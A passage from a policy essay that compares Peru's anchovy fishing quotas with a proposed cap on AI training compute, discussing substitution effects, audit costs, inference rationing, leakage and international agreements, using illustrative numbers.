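### Data, algorithms and deployment

A compute cap could also push developers into activities it didn't cover. Money they couldn't spend on training would be available for data, researchers or selling existing models.

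Suppose a developer spends $10 billion a year, $7 billion of it on training compute and $3 billion on data and research, and its progress follows an invented formula:

progress ∝ compute⁰·⁷ × data and research⁰·³

If a cap cuts a developer's compute spending from $7 billion to $4 billion and the developer saves the other $3 billion, its progress falls by 32%. If it spends the $3 billion on data and research instead, progress falls by only 17%, so moving the money cancels almost half of the cap's effect. The real exponents behind these figures could be quite different, and good data may be hard to buy at any price, but a regulator that ignored this response would overestimate how much time the cap gained.

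Some of the harm would fall on people outside the industry, as it did around the fishmeal plants. Developers short of compute would have more reason to train on customers' private conversations or to record employees at work. They might also release models sooner, or give them wider access to email, bank accounts and company systems, because deployment would be one of the few ways left to get ahead. A model trained with less compute could then do more harm if more people relied on it for more important tasks.

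This could happen even if every developer obeyed the cap, just as the fishmeal plants could make their neighbours ill without breaking the new rules. Before the cap begins, a government could start measuring incidents, privacy complaints and the permissions developers give their models, so that it has a baseline for detecting the problem later.

### What a wider scheme would cost

Giving every artisanal boat a quota would require Peru to register and inspect 23,138 boats, about 29 times the 794 industrial boats that landed northern-central anchovy in the first season of 2013. Monitoring the fishmeal plants that buy the fish would be easier. Oceana counts ten illegal plants around Pisco. In three other regions, it counts 25 plants that are supposed to process fish waste but also use anchovy meant for people. Inspecting these 35 plants properly might accomplish more than inspecting thousands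 of boats, although illegal plants can move.

Peru could also put both fleets under one total limit. Subpesca's decree for northern Chile does this by setting an artisanal share inside the overall anchovy limit. If the small boats' catch grew, Peru would then have to stop their fishing or take tonnage from the industrial fleet. It would still need reliable records of what the small boats land.

Lowering the threshold of a compute cap would quickly become expensive. Suppose developers carry out ten training runs a year above 10²⁶ operations, 100 above 10²⁵ and 1,000 above 10²⁴, and an audit costs $1 million per run. Auditing the runs above 10²⁶ would cost $10 million a year. Lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ would add $90 million, and lowering it again to 10²⁴ would add another $900 million, though each step would bring roughly the same amount of additional compute into the system. As with the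 fishmeal plants, it would be cheaper to monitor the suppliers of compute. A regulator could require cloud companies to report customers whose total use passes some limit, even if they divide it into many small runs.

Covering inference would remove the incentive to relabel training as inference, and Bornstein and Bedi have proposed a way to ration it. But this would also ration a service that more than a billion people use. The regulator could reduce the effect on those users by exempting inference sold to outside customers and limiting only what developers use for their own research. It would then need to check that large customers weren't part of the same company as the developer.

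Emission limits on the fishmeal plants would address the harm more directly than changing the fishing season. The industry had about 110 plants before the reform, so the estimated health cost per plant is $1.6 million to $3.1 million a year. Equipment that removed most of the damage would be worth buying if it cost less than that. The equivalent rule for AI would require models to be tested before wide release, whatever their training compute. This would bring back the difficult judgements about capability that a compute cap was meant to avoid.

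Managing the southern stock requires an agreement with Chile, however much Peru spends on inspections. A compute agreement might likewise have to offer China a larger share of the cap than its present computing power would. American developers would object, but this could be a reasonable concession in exchange for ending the race between the two countries.

### The case for partial coverage

Peru's quota system had gaps, but it covered most of the industrial fishery. The north-central region supplied 82% to 93% of industrial landings from 2006 to 2013, and the fleet there shrank and slowed down even though small boats and Chilean boats were not bound by the quotas. Young and Lankester argue that the quota programme also helped expose problems in the small-scale fleets and could provide a basis for solving them.

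A similar argument supports a partial compute cap. A few companies do the largest training runs, so a government could slow those runs without regulating every university. Having a chip register and a functioning permit system would also make it easier to admit other countries later. Even a delay of a few months might let software companies fix flaws before criminals had models that could exploit them.

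The argument against partial coverage is that it moves activity to places with weaker rules. Economists call this *leakage*:

leakage = extra activity outside ÷ reduction inside

If covered developers give up 100 units of compute and outsiders add 40, leakage is 40%. For a fish stock, anything below 100% means that boats take fewer fish in total. Compute is different because an operation may be more dangerous in one developer's hands than in another's. If risk is proportional to compute, a partial cap lowers the total risk only when

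leakage × (risk per operation outside ÷ risk per operation inside) < 1

With 40% leakage, the cap lowers overall risk if outsiders are twice as risky as quota holders, but raises it if they are three times as risky. Nobody has measured the leakage rate or the relative risk for AI. People who trust the leading American developers more than their rivals will tend to think the relative risk is high, while people who think all frontier training is about equally dangerous will put it near 1.

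Peru had less leakage than its list of gaps might suggest. The northern quotas didn't drive the fleet south. Southern landings fell from 821,000 tonnes in 2008 to 575,000 in 2013, though Kroetz and colleagues found that in most seasons 10 to 15 of the boats there had previously fished only in the north. The small-boat fleet was already expanding before 2009, so the quotas can't have started its growth, although higher anchovy prices may have encouraged it. The pollution is the clearest case of a problem that the reform itself made worse.

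Leakage could be higher for compute than for fishing because of the market for chips. When developers under a cap stop buying chips, the price falls and developers elsewhere can buy more, whereas scrapping a Peruvian boat doesn't make fishing cheaper for Chile. Researchers who can't get enough compute for their experiments might also move to a country without a cap. A government that caps training compute should therefore control where the spare chips go from the day the cap takes effect, including chips that its own cloud companies rent to foreign customers.
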